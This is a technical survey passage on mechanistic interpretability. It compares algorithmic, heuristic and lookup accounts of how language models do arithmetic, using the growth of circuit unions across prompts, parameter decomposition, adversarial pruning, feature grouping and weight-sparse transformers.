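An algorithm and a set of heuristics (simple rules that each help on a limited set of inputs) might leave different growth curves, but an algorithm with many specialized parts can leave the same curve as a set of heuristics. A larger difference should appear between a model that stores every answer separately and one that sends every prompt through the same few components. In addition, the best-studied case, some researchers have described an algorithm and others a set of heuristics. Their accounts conflict less than they seem to, partly because each study counts something different.

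### Four hypotheses and their curves

Suppose a researcher traces two-digit sums without any measurement error. There are at least four ways the model could be adding:

- It runs a compact algorithm that uses the same components on every sum. The union stops growing almost immediately, near the size of one prompt circuit.
- It combines a finite set of heuristics, and each sum uses only those that apply to it. The union levels off once every heuristic has come up, far above the size of one prompt circuit.
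- It looks up each sum separately. The union grows for as long as new sums appear.
- It runs an algorithm that uses nearly every component on every sum. No prompt has a small circuit, so the union has no room to grow.

The next table gives approximate union sizes for four invented models. The heuristics model is the earlier one, with 20 components that act on every prompt and 1,000 that each act on 2% of prompts. The lookup model has 20 shared components and another 20 for each sum.

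| Different sums traced | Compact algorithm | Heuristics | Lookup | Algorithm using everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 300,000 |
| 10 | 40 | 203 | 220 | 300,000 |
| 100 | 40 | 887 | 2,020 | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 1,020 | 20,020 | 300,000 |

Heuristics and lookup are hard to distinguish after ten sums but easy to distinguish after 1,000. The lookup curve must also flatten eventually, because there are only 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. A researcher can test whether a curve flattened because the model has no more rules or because the dataset has no more sums by allowing numbers up to 999. This gives a million sums, so a lookup table would need about a hundred times as many components. A rule such as "the answer is even" would cover the new sums without more components.

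### Why the shape isn't enough

A plateau doesn't prove that the model runs an algorithm, because broad heuristics also produce an early plateau. If every heuristic applied to half of all sums, about 99% of them would apply to at least one of seven random sums, and the union would level off at twice the size of one prompt circuit. Even a lookup table can produce a plateau if the model stores many items in the same neurons, each as a different pattern of activity. Heads and MLP blocks recur on almost any set of prompts, so an early plateau is nearly guaranteed when those are the components counted. It is also difficult to confirm a plateau from a finite sample.

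Growth in the set of needed components doesn't prove that the model uses heuristics, because an algorithm also needs components to represent whatever it is working on. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers column by column and has a separate component for each entry in its addition tables. It needs 100 components for the ones column, one for each pair of digits, and 200 for the tens column, because each pair can come with or without a carry. Any one sum uses two of these 300 components. Together, 100 random sums use about 142 different components, and 1,000 use about 298.

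The union thus levels off at 150 times the size of one prompt's circuit, as it could for a large set of heuristics. But the model is running an algorithm by any ordinary standard, because its procedure gets every sum right and also works on longer numbers. The union also grows across the prompts about Dallas and Oakland, which need features for different states even if the model goes through the same steps for both.

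A plateau at 300 components rules out a lookup table with a separate component for each of 10,000 sums. But it doesn't show whether the 300 components amount to an algorithm, because that depends on how they work together, and a growth curve records only which components appear.

### Modular addition, where the algorithm is known

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) studied a one-layer transformer whose algorithm researchers have worked out. The transformer was trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), 55 + 71 gives 13 with a modulus of 113, because the ordinary sum is 126 and the count returns to 0 at 113.

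The network turns addition into rotation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarizes the computation, which has three steps:

1. Represent the numbers a and b as angles at a few frequencies. At frequency k, the angle for a is 2πka/113.
2. Combine these in the hidden neurons to get the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/113.
3. Give each candidate answer c a logit proportional to the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over all the frequencies used.

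If c is the right answer, every angle in step 3 is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. One frequency wouldn't separate the candidates well. For 55 + 71 at frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 but 14 scores 0.998, because a cosine is nearly flat around its peak. With three frequencies, say 10, 25 and 40, the right answer scores 3 and 14 scores only 0.42.

The main network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies. If we count frequencies as components, every prompt's circuit contains the same five, and the growth curve is flat across all 12,769 pairs of numbers. The curve for neurons would probably look different. Each neuron's input rises and falls in waves as the numbers change, so a neuron is likely to matter on a large share of prompts. One prompt would then need many of the neurons, and a handful of prompts would need nearly all of them. The same computation can therefore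 look like a compact algorithm or like one that uses nearly every component, depending on what we count. A method that scores neurons individually wouldn't reveal the five frequencies.

The size of the plateau can also vary between networks that use the same algorithm. Four more networks trained from different random starting points all added by rotation, but their number of key frequencies varied. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compared two networks trained with different learning rules on a modulus of 31. It measured the effect of keeping or removing each network's leading frequencies, and compared this with the effect of doing the same to random frequencies. Both networks relied on a small set of frequencies, but one spread its dependence over more of them.

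### A power-law supply of skills

A union can also keep growing because a dataset calls for more and more skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that models learn discrete skills, which they call quanta, and that the use of these skills follows a power law. If we rank skills from most to least used, the chance that a random prediction uses the skill at rank k is proportional to

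k^−(α + 1).

They introduced this model to explain why language models improve so smoothly as they get larger. A larger model learns more skills, but each extra skill is rarer and reduces the average error by less. In this theory, α equals the exponent in the relationship between model size and error, which they measured at 0.083 for the Pythia models.

The theory also implies a growth curve, although their paper doesn't derive one. If each prompt uses one skill and each skill has its own components, the union after n prompts is roughly proportional to n^(1/(α + 1)). With α = 0.083, the exponent is 0.92, so tracing 100 times as many prompts would make the union about 70 times as large.

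To check the power law, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently. They grouped tokens for which the gradient of the model's error pointed in similar directions, assuming that similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism. One group contained numbers that continued various sequences, but in most groups the predicted token was the same. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory predicts. The researchers estimate an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so this is a very rough match. A slope of −1.24 would make the union 41 times as large instead of 70.

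Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that most predictions probably use several skills, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. But even if the theory is right, it doesn't favor heuristics over algorithms, because a skill, by their definition, can retrieve a fact or implement an algorithm. A model with thousands of compact algorithms, one for each task, would produce a steadily growing curve on general text and a flat one on each task. To learn how a model adds, we therefore need to trace additions rather than a broad sample of text.

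### The evidence for heuristics in arithmetic

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides most earlier work on addition in language models into two camps, one with evidence for algorithms and one with evidence for heuristics. The best-known work in the heuristic camp is *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024). They studied four models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and all four basic operations, and used only prompts that the models answered correctly.

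In Llama 3 8B, activation patching identified a small number of attention heads that copy the numbers and the operator to the final position. Six heads were enough for every operation except multiplication, which needed 20. MLP blocks from the middle of the model onward then produce the answer. With all the MLP blocks included, these circuits had an average faithfulness of 0.96.

The researchers next ranked the neurons in the last 16 layers by their average effect on the answer. The top 200 in each layer (about 1.5%), or 3,200 neurons per operation, were enough for high faithfulness. They mapped each neuron's activity over every pair of numbers and found recognizable patterns. One neuron was active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons responded when the second number left a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, or when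 both numbers were the same.

To label neurons automatically, Nikankin and colleagues checked each one against a list of candidate rules. If a rule covers k of the possible prompts, they took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active and counted a match if the rule covered at least 60% of them. For neurons that promote answers directly, they also considered how much each neuron raised the right answer. They matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one rule.

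A 60% threshold is hard to meet for narrow rules but easy for broad ones. Even if a neuron's activity were unrelated to whether the first number was even, about half of its top prompts would still have an even first number. A slight tendency to activate more on even numbers would therefore be enough for a match.

Nikankin and colleagues also report that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. This figure seems to come from the average Jaccard overlap of 54% between two operations. Two sets of 3,200 neurons with that overlap share about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each set, so probably 30% or less of an operation's important neurons are unique to it. Adding a second operation would enlarge the combined set of important neurons by about 30%.

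### What the ablations show

Nikankin and colleagues tested the heuristics with two ablation experiments. In the first, they zeroed every neuron that matched a given heuristic and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that the heuristic covers and 100 that it doesn't. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the covered prompts, and generally by less on the others. They suggest that it didn't fall further on the covered prompts because some neurons don't respond to every prompt their heuristic covers, and because each prompt has other heuristics that still support the right answer.

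In the second experiment, the researchers selected neurons separately for each prompt. They used the two numbers and the right answer to work out which heuristics should apply, then zeroed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This reduced accuracy far more than zeroing the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

They repeated the second experiment throughout the training of Pythia-6.9B, from the first checkpoint with good arithmetic performance to the last. Removing 25 prompt-matched neurons from each of 18 layers, about 450 in total, nearly abolished accuracy at every checkpoint, while removing randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less damage. That total isn't the size of a prompt circuit, because neurons can be necessary for an answer without being enough to produce it. The final model got 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and the experiment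 used only the prompts it answered correctly.

These results are strong evidence against a lookup table with a separate neuron for each sum, because this range has 90,601 possible additions and 3,200 neurons with broad patterns account for most of the model's performance on them. The results are weaker evidence against an algorithm, because the column-by-column model above would also have components that match a given prompt's digits, and removing those components would ruin its answer.

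Llama 3 8B's arithmetic errors don't seem to come from missing heuristics. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the prompts with wrong answers had slightly more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer less total support. If this holds generally, a larger union of components across prompts wouldn't mean better arithmetic.

### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models add ordinary numbers much as the small network adds modular ones. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In all three, they could approximate the internal representation of a number a with nine quantities: a itself, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this representation a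 helix because the sines and cosines trace circles while a increases steadily.

Their account of GPT-J has four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own token positions.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the final position.
3. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. Later MLP blocks convert that helix into logits for the answer.

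Patching in the fitted helix for a + b in place of the real activity at the final position restored much of the model's preference for the right answer. At some layers, the helix worked better than a generic 27-dimensional summary of the activity, though it has only nine dimensions.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads had 84% of the effect of patching all of them, and that 11 of its 28 MLP blocks were enough for 95%. When they kept 4,587 neurons (1% of the total) and ablated the rest, the model still answered 80% of prompts correctly. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs.

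The account doesn't explain how the model gets from the helices for a and b to the helix for a + b, which is the addition itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate the computation. The fit for a + b was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and they say that rotation could be "one method of an ensemble".

### Addition by digits

The attribution graphs of Lindsey and colleagues show Claude 3.5 Haiku computing 36 + 59 along two parallel routes. One estimates that the answer is near 92, and the other finds the last digit using the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Together, they give 95. The researchers compare the features for pairs of final digits to entries in a lookup table.

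The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is far more general than a memorized sum. It is also active when the model predicts the end of an astronomical observation from its starting minute and usual length, and when the model predicts a journal's publication year from the volume number. In a citation where the year should be 1995, the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, and the model predicted 1998. We would expect this result if different digits used different components in the same procedure. The union of such features across prompts would grow until every pair of final digits had appeared.

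Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found a similar separation by digit in models that represent a number such as 347 as one token. For each column, they looked for neurons whose activity distinguished pairs of digits. They then copied the activity of those neurons from one sum to another. For example, copying the activity of the ones-column neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573.

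In Llama 3 8B, this gave exactly the intended answer on 51% of additions for the ones column, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates for Llama 3 70B were only 15% to 33.5%. Even when the top answer didn't change, the probability of the intended answer rose far more than that of answers with other digits changed. These results use the best selection threshold for each column, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

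The sums used to find the neurons had no carries. When the copied activity came from a sum with a carry, the model still mostly changed only one digit. Copying the ones-column activity from 347 + 415 = 762 favored 572 over 582, which suggests that other components handle the carry. These column circuits are therefore parts of an addition procedure, the rest of which remains unexplained.

### How much the accounts conflict

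The studies report very different numbers of neurons because they select neurons in different ways:

| Study | Neurons selected | Main model | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Largest average effect on the answer | Llama 3 8B | 3,200 per operation (about 1.5% of 16 layers) |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Largest estimated effect on the answer | GPT-J | 4,587 (1% of the model) |
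| Baeumel and colleagues | Activity that distinguishes pairs of digits | Llama 3 8B | 60.3% of the average layer examined |

The 60.3% figure doesn't contradict the smaller ones, because a neuron can respond reliably to digits without affecting the answer much. All three studies chose neurons for a whole dataset and none measured how many neurons one sum needs, so their counts aren't points on a growth curve.

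The descriptions of individual neurons are partly compatible too. A neuron that follows a wave of period 2 in a + b distinguishes even answers from odd ones, and one with a period of 10 favors answers with a particular last digit. One with a period of 100 might look like a detector for a range of answers. Nikankin and colleagues would classify all of these as heuristics. But some of the neurons they describe fit the helix less well, such as one for subtractions with answers divisible by 8.

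Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons are fragments of the column circuits. In a small, informal check, they found a neuron for even answers in the ones circuit and a neuron for answers from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. This is plausible, but they looked only at the neurons most sensitive to each column, and that selection would tend to produce such a match.

The rotation and heuristic accounts disagree about how components coordinate. In the rotation account, the model first constructs a representation of the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. In the heuristic account, many independent rules each give some support to the right answer, and their combined support determines the output. Both could be true of one model, because a set of heuristics might construct the helix for a + b, a step nobody has isolated.

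The studies also test different abilities. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured GPT-J's accuracy at 80.5% on sums of numbers below 100, with an instruction to output only a number. Nikankin and colleagues measured 23% on sums of numbers up to 300, with no instruction. Even within one model, the mechanism that works on small sums may differ from the one that occasionally works on larger sums.

### What addition should look like on a growth curve

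The two accounts suggest different growth curves for neurons, although none of the papers derives one. A neuron that follows a single wave is in the upper half of its range on about half of all sums. If it matters only on those sums, the union of circuits should level off within roughly ten prompts, at about twice the size of one prompt's circuit.

Narrow heuristics would take much longer. With numbers up to 300 and no negative answers, a rule for answers from 150 to 180 covers 9% of subtractions, so 50 random prompts would have a 99% chance of including at least one that uses it. Reaching the same chance would take about 700 prompts for the rule for two equal numbers, which covers 0.7%, and about 1,500 for a rule for the single answer 158, which covers 0.3%. A union of such rules should therefore be nearly complete after a few thousand subtractions, while a lookup table would keep growing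 through all 45,451.

Li and Subramani found little reuse of addition neurons, which fits narrow rules better than broad waves. But this is weak evidence for either account, because most neurons in circuits as large as theirs probably have little effect.

### Freeze the union and try new sums

A more direct test is to freeze the union, ablate everything outside it, and measure accuracy on sums that weren't traced. The choice of which sums to withhold matters a lot. These are the results we would expect for numbers up to 300:

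| Sums withheld from tracing | Same components on every sum | Column-by-column tables | Range and last-digit heuristics | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| All sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9 | Works | Fails | Mostly works | Fails |
| All sums with answers from 150 to 180 | Works | Works | Partly fails | Fails |

Column-by-column tables fail on the second group because the union lacks their entries for 6 and 9. Heuristics that depend on one number or on the answer should mostly be in the union already, because other sums use them too. On the third group, the tables work because the union has every digit pair they need, but the heuristics fail because the union lacks any that are specific to answers from 150 to 180. This failure would probably be only partial, since removing one type of heuristic lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy by an average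 of 29 points.

Every number should still appear in some traced sum. If 47 never appears, the union may lack components that represent 47, and the test could fail whatever procedure the model uses. The unablated model also has to get the withheld sums right.

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a related test on representations. They fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers from 0 to 99 and patched it in for the other 20%, where the helix still did better than the generic summary of the model's activity. GPT-J therefore seems to represent the held-out numbers the same way as the fitted ones, which would be surprising if it stored each number independently. The test didn't use a fixed set of components, so it doesn't show whether a frozen union would work.

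### Compare new sums with reworded old ones

The researcher can also keep the numbers the same and change the wording. After tracing 100 sums such as "36 + 59 =", the researcher traces 100 new sums in the same format and, separately, the original 100 rewritten as word problems, then checks how many new components each set adds to those already found. If the new sums add components but the word problems add very few, the added components depend on the numbers. If the word problems add most of them, those components probably deal with the format. If both sets add equally many, some of the growth may be noise, which the researcher can estimate by tracing the original prompts repeatedly.

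Growth on new sums alone could come from a lookup table, narrow heuristics or column-by-column tables, so this comparison works best together with the frozen union.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, come closest to the rewording half of this test. They gave three Llama 3 models the same kinds of arithmetic problem written in symbols, in Python code and in words. For each format and operation, they ranked neurons by their average effect over 100 prompts. In Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the three formats was greatest for the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as they included more. The most important neurons seem to depend least on wording. The overlap may have declined because some lower-ranked neurons handle only one format, or just because the rankings are noisier lower down.

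Keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved most of the model's performance, and removing them destroyed it. These experiments left the attention heads and earlier layers intact. The shared neurons also tended to match similar heuristics in each format. For addition, 54% of them had exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats, compared with 20% to 25% for the other operations.

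Naganna and colleagues then looked at problems the model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in one shared circuit rather than from separate circuits.

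That conclusion may be too strong. The copied activity comes from late layers at the final position, where the model has already begun to represent the answer. The most common heuristic types among the shared addition neurons concern the result's digits, remainders and range. Copying these neurons' activity may therefore copy the right answer, which would work even if the model had computed that answer differently in each format. The experiment is good evidence that the formats share a final stage for producing answers, but weaker evidence that they share the addition itself.

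A growth experiment would need to trace each prompt separately and include earlier layers and attention heads. Word problems also require the model to find the numbers and choose the operation, so the set of components will probably grow somewhat across rewordings under every hypothesis. To separate this growth from growth due to the arithmetic, the researcher could use the same word problem with many different numbers. The components that process the wording should mostly appear within the first few prompts, and any later growth would have to come from the numbers or from noise.

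## Can explanations of many prompts be joined into a shorter one?

Researchers can sometimes explain many prompts with far fewer statements than there are components in the union of their circuits, but those circuits first have to work when combined. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues made probably the most direct attempt so far in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They split the weights of a small language model into about 10,000 pieces, of which about 205 matter at a typical token, and trained the pieces so that circuits built from them should combine safely. It is still unclear whether they combine safely enough to explain the whole model.

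### Large unions with short descriptions

One rule may describe many components in a union. In the column-by-column model of addition, one rule describes all 100 components for the ones column: the component for digits i and j writes the last digit of i + j and signals a carry if the sum is 10 or more. A reader who knows this rule learns nothing new as the union grows from one of these components to all 100.

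Explanations of state-capital prompts compress less well. One sentence covers the steps for both the Dallas and Oakland prompts, but no rule connects a state's name to its capital's name, so a full explanation also needs a table with 50 rows. Union size alone doesn't show whether new components lengthen the procedure, add rows to a table, or are more instances of a known rule.

### A union of working circuits can fail

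Two circuits that are each perfectly faithful on their own prompt can form a union that is unfaithful on one of those prompts. Suppose three components affect the metric on the first prompt: a adds 5, b subtracts 4, and c adds 4. The full model scores 5, and so does a alone, because b and c cancel. A search for the smallest circuit would therefore keep only a. If the second prompt needs only b, the union of the two circuits is {a, b}, which scores 5 − 4 = 1 on the first prompt, a faithfulness of 20%.

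The union fails because b suppresses the first answer, and c, which normally offsets b, is in neither circuit. One solution is to define a circuit more strictly, so that the model's output must stay the same whichever other components the researcher adds back. The first prompt's circuit is then {a, b, c}, since {a, b} scores 1 and {a, c} scores 9. This circuit is three times as large, but adding the second prompt's circuit no longer changes the model's output on the first prompt.

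### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for components in a model's weights instead of its activity. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and writes that list as a sum of several lists of the same length, called parameter components. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, one component could hold all of them. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs that use the fact.

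The components have to add up to the original weights. On each input, the few components with the highest attribution scores have to reproduce the original output. Each component should also be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank (roughly, they respond to few directions in their input). Together, these goals are meant to give the shortest description of the machinery the network uses on each input. Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, with small errors, but didn't decompose a language model.

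Short descriptions of single inputs can be worthless when combined. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which someone invents a separate component for every training input and picks its values so that it gives the right output on that input. An extra component, which no input uses, makes the components sum to the original weights. Every input needs just one component, but the decomposition is a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network works. The number of components needed across the dataset would grow by one with every new input.

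### Training circuits to combine

The method that Bushnaq and colleagues developed, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is meant to rule out such lookup tables. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which detects one direction in the matrix's input and writes one direction to its output. Training works as follows:

1. A second network estimates the causal importance of every subcomponent at every token position, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed).
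2. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a strength between its importance and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full.
3. It compares the resulting output with the original model's, both for random strengths and for strengths that an optimizer has picked to do the most damage.
4. It adjusts the subcomponents and the importance estimates to reduce the difference. A penalty on total importance keeps the number of needed subcomponents low.

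If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of components needed on inputs x₁ and x₂, the model should therefore give nearly the same output with S₁ ∪ S₂ as with S₁ alone on x₁, and as with S₂ alone on x₂. The lookup table fails this test because adding the component invented for one input would spoil the output on another.

Another penalty is roughly f · log₂(1 + f) for a subcomponent that matters at f positions in a batch of text. One subcomponent needed at 512 positions has a penalty of about 4,609, while two needed at 256 positions each have a combined penalty of about 4,099. The penalty therefore favors specialized subcomponents over widely reused ones. Bushnaq and colleagues added it because one subcomponent could otherwise combine two unrelated mechanisms that the model rarely needs at the same time. Setting the penalty too low tended to produce fewer subcomponents, with mixed roles. A stronger penalty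 should enlarge the union while making each subcomponent easier to describe.

VPD, applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, used 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents available to it. On average, 205 of the 9,972 (2.1%) had an importance above zero at a given token position. The 9,972 are in effect a union over the training text, about 49 times the size of the average set for one position. The method had room for almost four times as many subcomponents, so lack of space doesn't explain why the union leveled off. But the count excludes very rarely used subcomponents, because it leaves out any whose average importance is one in a million or less.

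The 205 subcomponents reproduce the model only in part. Keeping only the needed subcomponents at each position raised the model's average prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Including the other subcomponents at random strengths brought the average loss down to 2.84. This is encouraging for joining explanations, because a joined explanation includes subcomponents that any one prompt may not need.

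Strengths chosen to do damage gave much worse results. The KL divergence from the original model's outputs was 0.83 after 20 optimization steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how much of this robustness is needed to combine explanations, or whether their decomposition has enough.

### Six subcomponents or 150

They then looked for the subcomponents behind single predictions. Plain pruning searches for a small set that gives the right next token when everything else is off. Adversarial pruning also requires the prediction to survive when an optimizer picks the strengths of everything else. The two methods gave circuits of very different sizes:

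| Predicted token | Plain pruning | Adversarial pruning |
|---|---|---|
| "her", after "The princess lost" | 6 | 150 |
| "his", after "The prince lost" | 6 | 160 |
| A closing angle bracket, after an opening one and "u, v" | 14 | 158 |

The six subcomponents for "her" form two interpretable pathways. One carries the information that "princess" is female, and the other detects the verb and promotes pronouns. With these six alone, the probability of "her" is 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model. But it falls below 0.0005 when an optimizer sets the strengths of the other subcomponents. The larger circuit keeps it at 0.443 in a similar test. The smaller circuit promotes the right word but lacks the parts that suppress competing words.

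Plain pruning, which turns off everything outside the circuit, can miss important parts. In the bracket example, removing five attention subcomponents from the full model cut the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same five from the pruned 158-subcomponent circuit left the probability at nearly 1, so plain pruning would label them unnecessary.

Pruning also affects how much two circuits overlap. The larger circuits for "her" and "his" share 95 subcomponents, so their union has 150 + 160 − 95 = 215, 43% more than the circuit for "her" alone. The two six-subcomponent circuits share none, so their union is twice the size of either. Yet two of the six subcomponents for "his" also appear in the larger circuit for "her". Someone who traced only the small circuits might conclude that the model uses unrelated mechanisms for two nearly identical sentences.

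This is only one pair of prompts, and the researchers used a weaker size penalty for "his" than for "her". Still, it suggests that searching for the smallest sufficient circuit can make a growth curve start too low and rise too steeply.

### Bits for one position and bits for the dataset

Merging subcomponents that usually matter together can shorten a description. To decide which ones to merge, Bushnaq and colleagues use the cost

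cost = Σ sᵢ · (log₂ k + α · rᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of token positions at which group i matters, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. A group matters wherever at least one of its subcomponents does.

The two terms correspond to two kinds of reader. Someone studying the whole dataset has a dictionary of all k groups, so they need only a label of log₂ k bits for each group that matters at a position. Someone studying one position in isolation has no dictionary and needs the contents of each group, which take longer to describe when the group has more subcomponents. The number α sets how much weight this second description gets.

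Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that a label takes 10 bits, and α is 4. Two subcomponents each matter at 100 positions. Kept apart, they cost 200 × (10 + 4) = 2,800. If 90 of their positions coincide, the merged group matters at 110 positions and costs 110 × (10 + 8) = 1,980. With less overlap, merging stops being worthwhile:

| Positions where both matter | Cost kept apart | Cost merged |
|---|---|---|
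| 90 | 2,800 | 1,980 |
| 20 | 2,800 | 3,240 |
| 0 | 2,800 | 3,600 |

Merging reduces the number of labels, but it makes the reader look at both subcomponents even where only one matters. It also leaves one fewer group to choose from, which slightly shortens every other label. If the other 1,022 groups each matter at 100 positions, this saves another 144 bits, too few to change any of the comparisons in the table.

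Grouping components can make explanations much shorter when the rare ones come in bundles. In one version of the earlier invented model, the 1,000 rare components are split into 50 bundles of 20, and each prompt uses one bundle plus the 20 common components. Listing a prompt's 40 components individually takes about 400 bits. If the common components form one group and each bundle forms another, there are 51 groups, and a prompt's components can be listed with two group labels, which take about 11 bits. The union has 1,020 components either way.

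This description length leaves out the dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues justify this by noting that one has to transmit the dictionary only once, so its share becomes negligible for a large enough dataset. Union size then affects this length only through log₂ k, so doubling the number of groups adds just one bit to each label. But a person who wants to understand the model has to study every entry in the dictionary, and that may be most of their work.

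They rarely used the merged groups, because single subcomponents were usually interpretable already, and they didn't tune α carefully. They also point out that the weights in use can have a short description even when the computation doesn't. Two subcomponents may be easy to describe separately but interact in a complicated way, and the description length doesn't count interactions.

### Grouping components by role

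A cost based on joint appearance can't identify components that do the same job on different prompts. The components for Texas and California may never matter together, so merging them would raise the cost, as in the last row of the table. To write one explanation for both prompts, a researcher has to group components by role. Rai and colleagues instead sorted the prompts before building circuits, which divides up the dataset rather than the components.

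In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) assign roles to the features of one attribution graph by measuring their activity on several related prompts. For the Dallas prompt, these include "A state in the United States is Texas". A feature that is always most active on "Texas" gets the label "Texas". A feature in the later layers that is most active just before the word "capital" gets the label "say capital", even if it looks like a detector for "is" on the original prompt.

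In Gemma 2 2B, the Dallas graph had 1,182 features, and these rules placed 458 of them in eight groups. The groups had a completeness score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for five groups that a person had made from 21 features.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to swap one state for another. They suppressed the groups for the original city, state or capital and amplified the matching groups from another state's graph. Over all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, the model named the intended capital 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features. The same procedure worked on 77.8% of pairs for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names.

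These rates are somewhat optimistic because they are for the best combination of groups and the best strength for each pair. The best combination also varied between target states. Even so, the results for states are good evidence that one template, with slots for a city, a state and a capital, covers an important part of what 50 separate graphs contain, although the table of facts that fills the slots is as long as before.

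*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping of neurons across prompts. For each neuron on each prompt, it calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. Two neurons count as similar if they match on both measures, averaged over the prompts on which both neurons appear. When both matches were required, neurons with opposite effects almost never ended up in the same group, whereas simpler clustering methods produced groups in which 10% to 23% of the pairs had opposite effects.

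A language model then describes each group. On questions about state capitals, its descriptions predicted which input tokens mattered about as well as human descriptions did (average correlation of 0.77 versus 0.78), and predicted the effects on the output better (0.81 versus 0.65).

ADAG still needs a person to choose the number of groups. It also sets the similarity of two neurons to zero if they never appear on the same prompt. It could therefore miss the parallel between neurons for Texas and California, unless other neurons that appear on both prompts link them.

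### Models with few connections

Another option is to train a model whose circuits are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. Across 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction loss.

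One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections in all, and the task uses 9 of them. Someone could in principle trace the other 32 from the weights, without collecting prompts until the union of their circuits stops growing. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports this possibility. It reports that many single weights in weight-sparse models have a meaning that people can describe, unlike in ordinary models.

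Other circuits would be harder to trace this way. The one for closing nested lists has six main channels with 283 connections. Gao and colleagues still used their explanation of it to predict that the model would fail on very long lists. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The full sparse model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

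The main practical drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them to ever match the most capable models.

A circuit can also be easy to read and still misdescribe the model. Gao and colleagues mean-ablate every node outside the circuit and search for the smallest set of nodes that does the task well. This search can find a set that works only because the omitted effects cancel, like b and c in the example above, or one that uses a shortcut the full model doesn't use. If all the single-quoted strings in the data happened to be short, the search might keep nodes that respond to length. Bushnaq and colleagues' own six-subcomponent circuit for "her" has this problem, and they think much of the literature on pruned circuits does too, because few methods test a circuit against adversarial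 ablations.

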